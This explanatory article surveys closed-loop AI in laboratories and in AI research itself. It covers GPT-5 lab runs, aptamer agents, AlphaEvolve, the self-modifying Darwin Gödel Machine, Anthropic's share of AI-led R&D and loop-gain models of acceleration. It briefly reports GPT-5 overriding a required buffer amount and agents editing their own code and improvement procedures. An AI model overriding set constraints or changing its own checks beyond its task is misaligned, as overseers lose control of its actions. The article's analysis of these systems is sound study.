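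The A-Lab at Berkeley makes inorganic materials from powders. Robots mix and bake the ingredients, then scan the product with X-rays, and the result feeds into the next recipe. In 2023 its team reported in Nature that it had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

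The dispute shows that an accurate measurement can still lead to wrong conclusions. An X-ray scan produces a pattern of peaks, and software must infer which crystal produced it. Two crystals with the same elements in slightly different arrangements can have similar patterns. Even a correct identification doesn't establish that a material is new, because that depends on what other people have already made. A loop that counts every apparent match as a success could therefore treat misinterpreted scans as correct results and learn from them.

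People also keep the A-Lab running. When a rack jams or a sample spills, work stops. A graduate student gets an alert, sometimes in the middle of the night, and tries to fix the problem remotely. Early on, the team attached a fake finger to one machine so the robots could press its start button. The laboratory now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and people refine the machines and set the direction of research.

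### GPT-5 and cheaper protein

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, salts, sugars and *lysate*, the contents of broken-open cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston and had the model search for cheaper mixtures. Joy Jiao of OpenAI told Scientific American (*AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*) that experimental designs are hard to produce and hard to verify. The team had the mixtures make a green fluorescent protein, whose brightness shows how much of it each mixture has made.

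The goal was to minimise

cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture / grams of protein per litre.

The best published mixture cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams per litre, which works out to $698 per gram. GPT-5 could lower the cost per gram by using cheaper ingredients or by raising the yield.

In each round, GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each with four copies of 78 mixtures, plus controls. Software rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots then mixed the ingredients, usually incubated them for 20 hours and measured the fluorescence. GPT-5 read the results, wrote notes on what might explain them and designed the next plates. After six rounds over six months, the cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the earlier mixture, and yielded 27% more protein.

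The comparison has some weaknesses. It uses the earlier team's published figures, and the new results come from 2-millilitre tubes that people filled by hand. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in those tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells used for the search, where the earlier mixture yielded about 0.25.

It is also hard to tell how much GPT-5 learned from its own experiments. Before the fourth round, staff improved the lysate and changed the DNA. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best mixture. Performance then jumped, but the experiment can't separate these causes. Smith and colleagues did not run Bayesian optimisation on the same robots, a comparison that would have shown what the language model added.

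People chose the protein and the goal, wrote the robots' protocols, made the lysate, and loaded and unloaded materials. They also bought many of the ingredients GPT-5 suggested. In the first round, copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, as recorded in GPT-5's notes. Staff diluted some stock solutions and changed others to stop them from forming solids, and the typical variation fell to 17%.

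The paper reports 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in its results section, but over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in its discussion. Only two plates had serious design faults. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required amount of buffer and exceeded the total volume, so staff added a rule against this. In the other, it made a unit conversion error, and every well contained only glucose and ribose.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that its results cover only one protein and one synthesis system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, they detected nine of them.

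### When the measurement rewards the wrong thing

Aptamers are short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a particular target. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents at Google design DNA aptamers for two proteins, thrombin and myoglobin. A company can synthesise the designs without growing cells, so a round took about 10 days and cost about $3 per design.

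Each of the three rounds tested about 1,000 strands. The laboratory attached the protein to magnetic beads, mixed in the DNA, pulled the beads out and sequenced the strands that came with them. A strand counted as a hit if it bound the protein significantly, after a correction for strands that stick to bare beads.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits among new thrombin designs | 0% | 26.0% | 42.1% |
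| Hits among new myoglobin designs | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Myoglobin binders that did not also bind other proteins | 75.0% | 19.1% | 72.4% |

In the second round, the agents still relied heavily on a folded DNA shape called a G-quadruplex for myoglobin. Many of these strands stuck to almost anything, including the beads and other proteins. An agent identified the problem from the sequencing data without human help, and the third round used mostly other shapes. A loop without the bare-bead controls could have kept producing sticky DNA while its score rose. Cutts and colleagues saw this happen when a classifier trained on uncorrected early data learned to treat sequences typical of G-quadruplexes as a sign of good binding.

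Physical tests were necessary because most software predictions could not reliably separate hits from misses. On the third-round myoglobin designs, structure-prediction models and DNA language models did about as well as chance or worse. Two simpler measures of how well a strand folds did better, but they use no information about the protein.

The rising hit rates reflect more than learning, because the researchers replaced the first-round agent system with a more specialised one for the later rounds. The hit rate for thrombin was 0% because the fixed ends of each strand had folded onto the part that was supposed to bind. The strongest thrombin binders were modified versions of published aptamers, while entirely new designs bound weakly in follow-up tests.

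People chose the proteins and kept the test solution the same throughout. The agents suggested changes to the solution, which the researchers logged but did not make. People also still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots, according to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report on Google's laboratory work.

### Learning to use the equipment

A laboratory agent also has to learn how its equipment behaves. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, Google software that keeps a digital model of the bench and tests each set of commands on that model before the equipment runs them. In one case, VERID stopped an agent from lowering eight pipette tips, which spanned 72.0 millimetres, into a trough 71.2 millimetres long.

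The digital model could not predict every fault. A robot was supposed to halve the concentration of a dye at each step but reduced it much less. The agent suspected poor mixing. A human operator watched the video and traced the problem to the pipette tips, which were touching the bottom of the wells. Dense dye had settled there, and the floor partly blocked the tips' openings. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres almost entirely fixed the problem.

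In another experiment, one of the eight tips seemed to deliver too little dye. The agent found on its own that the other seven, which had been used for stirring, carried extra dye on their inner walls. When it left a different tip dry, the apparent shortfall moved to that tip.

Delley and colleagues also set up a physical version of the proposer and solver. An automated Challenger mixes pairs of dyes, and a Solver has to work out the proportions using one plate, a limited number of tips and an ordinary camera. A separate instrument provides the final score, where zero is perfect. One Solver's score worsened from 247 to 307 over four cycles, partly because it had added concentrated dye that overloaded the camera's red channel. It recorded this in its notes, and the next Solver read them and scored 58 on a new challenge after two cycles.

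That improvement may be partly due to luck, because an earlier Solver with no notes had scored 85 on another challenge. Notes also did not help a Solver that had to plan its whole experiment in advance. It scored 162, compared with 142 for its predecessor.

*LabApprentice* (2026) gives a robot arm a growing store of programs, written skills and measurements while the model's weights stay frozen. For example, the agent measured how much liquid still arrived after it stopped pouring and saved a rule to stop that much earlier. Its completion time fell by 22–59% between the first and last run of each repeated task. With an empty store, it took 1.6 to 3.5 times as long in single comparison runs of pouring and splitting, so the stored skills probably explain much of the gain.

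### How many cycles fit into a year

| Time per cycle | Cycles per year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 31.5 million | Running a short program |
| 1 hour | 8,760 | A quick laboratory measurement |
| 1 week | 52 | A slow culture or materials test |
| 10 days | 36 | Google's aptamer rounds |
| 3–6 weeks | About 9–17 | Designing and testing a new protein |

These figures are for a laboratory that never stops. The OpenAI and Ginkgo project completed only six rounds in six months, although most incubations took less than a day.

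Laboratories partly make up for slow cycles by running many tests at once. Suppose a reaction starts to work above some unknown temperature, and a laboratory wants to know which of 1,024 narrow ranges contains it. If the laboratory tests the middle of the remaining range each time, it needs 10 tests in 10 rounds. It could instead finish in two rounds of 31 tests each, or in a single round of 1,023 tests. If each round takes a week, the larger batches save up to nine weeks but use far more material.

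Large batches can't fully replace repeated updates. DeepSeek's R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each using answers from the latest version of the model. At one step a week, this would take 200 years. The biotechnology company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, so the number of rounds may limit training more than the number of tests. The limit on rounds helps explain why laboratory agents start from pretrained models and save lessons as notes. Smith and colleagues, however, think their project, which produced almost 150,000 data points, shows that such laboratories can generate enough data for reinforcement learning.

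Speed may matter less for the biggest discoveries. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are limited by intelligence, not by the number of experiments. His company develops AI for scientific reasoning, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, finds that getting answers quickly keeps people engaged with the problem, which changes the questions they ask.

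### A full scientific cycle, and whether it understands

In *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review accepted in January 2026, Zenil, Tegner, King and colleagues expect AI to come close to completing the whole scientific cycle with little human intervention. They list four jobs that people still do: curating data, setting hyperparameters, judging whether results are interpretable, and deciding what counts as a satisfactory explanation.

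The last of these is the hardest to measure. A plate reader can show that a mixture produces more protein, but not whether the proposed reason is good enough. Zenil and colleagues also warn that systems trained repeatedly on their own output could narrow what science investigates, a scientific counterpart of model collapse. They recommend "graded autonomy", in which a loop runs at machine speed but stays tied to human priorities and mechanisms that people can verify. *From execution loop to reasoning loop in autonomous materials research* is more sceptical about current systems, describing the cycle of running and optimising experiments as nearly closed but the cycle of scientific reasoning as not yet begun.

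Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, ask how anyone could recognise understanding in a machine. They start from a definition by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who say that a phenomenon can be understood if scientists have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. For instance, someone who understands buoyancy knows that a boat sits lower in fresh water than in the sea, without having to calculate the difference.

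Krenn and Champion turned this definition into a teaching test, related to the Turing test, in which a machine shows understanding by explaining a result to someone else. They acknowledge that the test can't be used on a large scale, so they ask whether a computer could calculate an approximation of understanding that a system could then try to increase.

Krenn's work shows that people can verify a result without understanding it. An AI system designed more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should be more sensitive than existing designs. Krenn and two colleagues could check the calculations, but after half a year they still could not see why the designs worked. Another program, Theseus, represents quantum-optics experiments as simplified graphs. People could quickly recognise the principle behind one of its solutions and apply it to more complicated cases.

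These examples concern human understanding and don't settle whether either program understood anything. It is also unclear whether GPT-5 understood its protein mixtures. It suggested that a cheap buffer raises the yield by keeping the acidity stable, which Smith and colleagues found plausible but in need of testing. A stronger test would be to have GPT-5 predict, before the experiment, how a mixture will perform with a new protein or in a different container. A system that failed this test could still find cheap mixtures, but its users would know less about the conditions under which those mixtures would stop working.

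### Robots that generate their own practice

Most humanoid robots stop learning once they go into use, although their surroundings change and their parts wear out. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that would let the robots keep improving. One group of methods generates the robot's own practice, and the survey arranges this group in five steps. Each step gives the robot more control over its experience and removes another human check.

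| Method | What the system generates | What people no longer have to provide | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Variations on recorded demonstrations | Most of the demonstrations | Whether a replay succeeds |
| Diffusion | New camera views with matching movements | Recordings of those situations | Rules about possible physical contact |
| Imagination | Experience inside a learned model of the world | Trials on the real robot | The learned model itself |
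| Autonomous curriculum | Rewards and training environments | Hand-designed rewards and exercises | Performance after training |
| Task discovery | The tasks themselves | The choice of what to learn | Tests generated along with the task |

MimicGen, an example of the first step, cuts a human demonstration into parts, adapts each part to a new arrangement of objects, and keeps the versions that work when replayed. It turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000. Robots trained on generated demonstrations did as well as robots trained on the same number of human demonstrations.

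Diffusion models generate new data directly. D-CODA, for example, generates wrist-camera images for a two-armed robot and the matching arm movements. Imagination methods also predict how events unfold. DreamGen generates videos of a robot doing unfamiliar tasks, then estimates the movements that would have produced them. A humanoid robot trained this way performed 22 new behaviours, although the recordings of a person controlling it covered only one pick-and-place task. As with any simulator, an error in the learned model may go unnoticed until the real robot fails.

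At the fourth step, a system called Eureka has a language model write reward functions as code, trains a simulated robot with each one and revises the code based on the results. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of tasks. People can at least read this code and check it for loopholes.

RoboGen also proposes the tasks itself. It then builds a simulated environment for each task, divides the task into parts, chooses how to learn each part and generates the training signals. If a task or its success test makes no sense, there is no human instruction to check it against.

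The order of the steps is a useful summary, but human input doesn't fall steadily from one to the next. Humanoid-Gen, a synthetic-data method, needs no demonstrations, though people supply labelled objects and a set of basic hand movements. DreamGen, two steps higher, still starts from recordings of a person controlling the robot. Real-world data also remains useful at the top step. Skills learned from tasks generated by the GenSim systems transferred to real robots without further training, but adding a small amount of real-world data raised performance to 20% above training on the real data alone.

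## Closed loops in AI research itself

Eureka writes a reward function for a robot, tests it in simulation and revises the code based on the results. Developers can use the same method on the software that produces AI, such as the routines that multiply matrices during training or a coding agent's tools. If a better routine or agent makes the next round of research faster, the loop can start to speed itself up.

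### Program search with frozen weights

In program search, a language model proposes changes to a piece of code, a scorer runs each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The model's weights stay frozen, and the results accumulate in a database of programs.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which used it on encryption code for Google's AI chips, describes its workflow as follows.

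1. A person writes instructions for the task, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any solution.
2. The system picks programs from its database and puts them in a prompt, and a language model writes modified versions.
3. The evaluator runs each version and gives it a score.
4. The highest-scoring correct programs join the database, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

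Suppose the task is to pack 100 boxes into as few vans as possible. The starting program puts each box in the first van with room for it and needs 24 vans. The model writes a version that sorts the boxes by size first and needs only 22. Another version needs only 20 but leaves three boxes unpacked, so the evaluator rejects it. An evaluator that counted only vans would have ranked that version first.

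A search that always builds on the best program can run out of useful changes. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps some variety, for example by running several populations of programs side by side or keeping the best program in each of several categories, such as short and long programs.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists applications of DeepMind's AlphaEvolve in data-centre scheduling, circuit design, matrix multiplication and compiler-generated code. DeepMind announced that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found had recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needed.

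AlphaEvolve also sped up a routine used in training Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. The routine became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine originally took up only about 5% of the training time, so even removing it entirely would have saved no more than that.

The model, the problem and the evaluator all stay fixed during a search, and getting the evaluator right can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The search method is easier to reproduce. An open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, although the two systems did not have equal computing budgets.

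### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs for other people to use, while *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that revises its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and measures the result.

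It starts with one coding agent, a frozen language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each iteration produces a new agent.

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers are more likely to be chosen and agents with many offspring less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
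3. It edits its own code to add the feature.
4. The new agent attempts the tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. SWE-bench tasks require changes to real Python projects, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. To save computing time, each new agent first attempted 10 tasks, and only the more promising agents went on to longer tests.

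The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the original agent and by the best agent after 80 iterations. Some rows give the evolved agent's results with a different language model, or on the benchmark that was not used to develop it.

| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, using o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
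| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |

The Polyglot score fell from 38.0 on the 50 tasks used during the search to 30.7 on the full benchmark. Some drop is normal when a system picks the best of many noisy scores, as with the 1,000 identical alloys. Even so, the agent had more than doubled its original score, and the changes also improved results with other models, so the benefit was not specific to one model.

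The changes were fairly ordinary software engineering. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to replace a specific piece of text. It also began making several attempts at a task and asking a language model to choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better agents were also better at improving agents by running a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. Its gains came early and soon tapered off. This is the most direct evidence in the experiment that improvements in the agents led to further improvements. Another version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. In the full system, by contrast, the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their parents.

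The agents could not change the language model's weights, the benchmarks, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring. They ran in an isolated sandbox with strict time limits. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and produced a new agent every four hours on average. The best agent roughly matched the best open-source, human-designed agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, but fell short of the leading closed-source ones.

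Later systems change some of the fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. A system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. On the first measure, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

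凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the rating scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. "Led" corresponds to AL4, where AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions and a person only supervises. Claude did not reach AL5 in any of the work measured, but it at least collaborated with a person in more than 90% of it.

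Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI contribution.

Using the same family of models for both jobs is a weakness because both could tend to overrate Claude's contribution. The scale also exaggerates some changes. If staff used to make a few decisions during a task and now only check the result, the task can move from just below AL4 to AL4 and count in full towards the 26%. The rise since February therefore doesn't mean Claude contributes 26 times as much.

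Leading a task is also different from deciding which task is worth doing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment that tested Claude on difficult points in real research sessions, where a researcher had to choose the next step. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Data from other companies suggest that long projects remain much harder than benchmarks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the longest tasks AI can complete with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

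### What a 26% share implies about speed

Suppose the tasks that Claude led used to take 26% of working time and now take none, while everything else takes as long as before. A project of 100 days would then take 74, and the speed-up would be

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35.

Computer engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law. It also applies to how much a faster matrix routine can save in Gemini's training, and to cases where AI writes code faster than people can review it, which The Next Web reports had happened at Anthropic.

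The true speed-up could be higher than 1.35, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. If that work took half as long, the project would take 37 days, for a speed-up of 2.7. But the tasks Claude leads still take some time. If they took a quarter of their former time and nothing else changed, the speed-up would be only 1.24.

The calculation also assumes that 26% of the work takes 26% of the time, which may not be true. It also compares the time needed for a fixed set of tasks, although researchers may do different things once AI makes some of them easy. A team that used to test its three most promising ideas might now test thirty and find a good one it would otherwise have skipped.

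### A doubling at Anthropic, and its possible causes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the overall effect on progress. Its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

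The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative.

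A rival explanation is that Anthropic benefited late from large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, when coding agents were still too weak to be a likely cause. A pseudonymous writer argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's showed a similar one only in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, by about a factor of two.

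This explanation fits the public scores without assuming any contribution from AI researchers. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgement that AI assistance now causes most of the acceleration, but METR's reasons for that judgement are redacted. METR does think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

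In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI must have much more than doubled research labour if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that power. Suppose training compute grows at a rate c and algorithmic efficiency at a rate m, so that overall progress is c + m. If only the algorithms speed up, by a factor k, then doubling overall progress requires

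c + km = 2(c + m), or k = 2 + c/m.

If compute previously contributed as much as algorithms, k is 3. If it contributed half as much, k is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

Better algorithms require ideas and experiments, and experiments require computing power. In a simple economic model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). If compute stays the same, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times as much labour because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

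Other estimates differ greatly, partly because nobody has measured how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that researchers would need to work about 5 times as fast to double overall progress, and disputes an Anthropic estimate that implies a factor of about 40.

### Loop gain

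Whether a speed-up keeps growing depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. Suppose better AI produces an improvement of size 1, which helps researchers make a further improvement of size g, then one of size g², and so on. The number g is the loop gain. If it is below 1, the total approaches

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g).

If g is 1 or more, the total grows without a fixed limit.

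| Loop gain g | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 26 | No limit |

Self-improvement is therefore not enough for runaway growth. A loop with a gain of 0.5 improves itself in every round, but all the later rounds together add only as much as the first. It is also hard to tell early on which kind of loop one is in. After three rounds, loops with gains of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 have produced 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3 times the first round's improvement. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is much larger than those differences.

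Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. The loop gain, g, is the product of the effects at each stage. For example, if 1% more capability yields 4% more labour, 1% more labour yields 0.5% more research effort, and 1% more effort yields 0.4% more capability, then g is 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the eventual total is 5. If a shortage of computing power halves the effect of labour, g falls to 0.4 and the eventual total to 1.7.

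Diminishing returns make g fall, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Suppose g starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 every round. The improvements grow at first but later shrink, and their total never exceeds about 8.4 times the first improvement. So a gain above 1 today would not guarantee unlimited growth. But g could also rise if better AI takes over more of the research.

After METR's assessment, Davidson concluded that the link from capability to labour was much stronger than he had thought, and the other two somewhat stronger. He considers the doubling evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power, but not a test of the more moderate view that computing power eventually limits progress to several times today's pace. The value of some algorithms may also be visible only in very large training runs, so small experiments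 would miss them. He thinks that whether progress would keep accelerating "could still go either way".

The formula also doesn't account for how long a round takes. The Darwin Gödel Machine could test a change to an agent within hours, but testing a change to pretraining may take months. If each round needs a three-month run, there can be at most four rounds in a year, however quickly AI proposes the changes.

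### The acceleration in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that bear more directly on pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argues that progress in AI comes largely from training models to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. It therefore proposes that developers track perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token.

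According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.1 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely ones.

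The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

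Some of the change could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set is small, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this switch could hide progress. But the switch happened in 2024, so it would not by itself explain a break in 2026.

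Even if the acceleration is real, the curve doesn't show what caused it. AI or people may have discovered better training methods, or OpenAI may have used more computing power or better data. In another LessWrong thread, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems with scaling up pretraining, applied the accumulated human work all at once, and then used computing power it already had. OpenAI had struggled with this scaling for about two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. The timing fits gw's explanation but doesn't rule out a contribution from AI.

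To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how much compute and data each model was trained with. They could then estimate how much of the fall in loss came from better algorithms, but they would still need records showing whether humans or AI systems came up with those algorithms.

Faster progress in pretraining also need not mean equally fast progress in what finished models can do. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and adds Anthropic's own loss curve. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that when perplexity stays the same, the ECI scores of openly available reasoning models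 still rise 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall.

In a December note, METR tried to explain why OpenAI's loss shows a break while two capability indexes, including the ECI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. A model that predicts single tokens better would not necessarily make better use of a long chain of reasoning. The note had received less review than METR's usual reports.

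### Evaluation as the missing part

Discovery Loop and Recursive Superintelligence are companies founded to automate AI research. This goal is broader than improving an agent built around a frozen model, because an automated researcher would also have to propose new training methods, run the experiments and decide which results to build on.

Deciding which results to build on may be the hardest of these jobs to automate. Experts had to work out what AlphaEvolve's evaluator should reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on the assumption that agents with better coding benchmark scores are also better at improving themselves. That is plausible for an agent made of code, but Zhang and colleagues call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient" as indicators of general AI development. They suggest that future systems could change the tasks along with the agent, so that one fixed benchmark no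 longer sets the direction of improvement.

Outside evaluators have a similar problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

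Research on training methods is especially hard to score. An agent might test 1,000 changes on a small model, with each run taking an hour, and keep the one that lowers the loss most. That change may do nothing for a model 10,000 times as large, or make it worse. Only a run lasting months would show this, so the agent could get a reliable score only a few times a year. Better predictions of large-scale results from small experiments would therefore speed up the loop more than generating ideas faster.

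## What people still supply, and whether the line has been crossed

An automated AI researcher would need a way to tell which results are worth building on, and so far people have provided it. People have also provided much else, even for systems with "zero" in their names.

### Six questions about seven systems

The table shows where each system got its starting weights, problems, test and goal, and who decided when to stop and whether to use the result. "The laboratory" refers to the GPT-5 project at Ginkgo Bioworks. The last row is a composite, because developers don't publish full recipes for their leading models.

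| System | Starting weights | Problems | Test | Goal | Decision to stop | Decision to use the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Random numbers | Its own games | Rules of Go | People | People | People |
| AlphaProof | Human code, text and proofs | Human problems translated by a model, plus its own variants | Lean | People | Lean for each proof, people for training | People |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pretraining on human text | Questions with known answers | A program that compares answers or runs test cases | People | People | People |
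| Absolute Zero | Pretraining on human text and code | The model, within three types that people designed | Python | People | People | People |
| AlphaEvolve | Pretraining on human text and code | People | An evaluator that people wrote | People | People | People |
| GPT-5 laboratory | Pretraining on human text | People chose the protein, GPT-5 the mixtures | A brightness reading | People | People | People |
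| Frontier model, late 2026 | Pretraining on human and synthetic text | People and models, in undisclosed proportions | Programs, proof checkers, model judges and human raters | People | People for training, the model within a task | People for release, the model within a task |

People set the goal in every row. A loop can find better ways to win at Go, but no game result shows that Go is worth playing. A system could propose its own goals, as RoboGen proposes tasks for robots, but it would need a further standard for choosing among them.

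Whether a system can start from random weights depends on how broad the task is. AlphaGo Zero could because even two players making random moves finish a game, and one of them wins. A model with random weights would rarely write a working program, so it would have few successes to learn from.

Systems can write their own problems when the test can check answers to new questions. For example, the rules of Go can score any game, and Python can run any program. R1-Zero's checker compared answers with known solutions, so someone had to supply a solution with each question. AlphaEvolve's users want a particular problem solved, so one the system chose itself would be no use to them.

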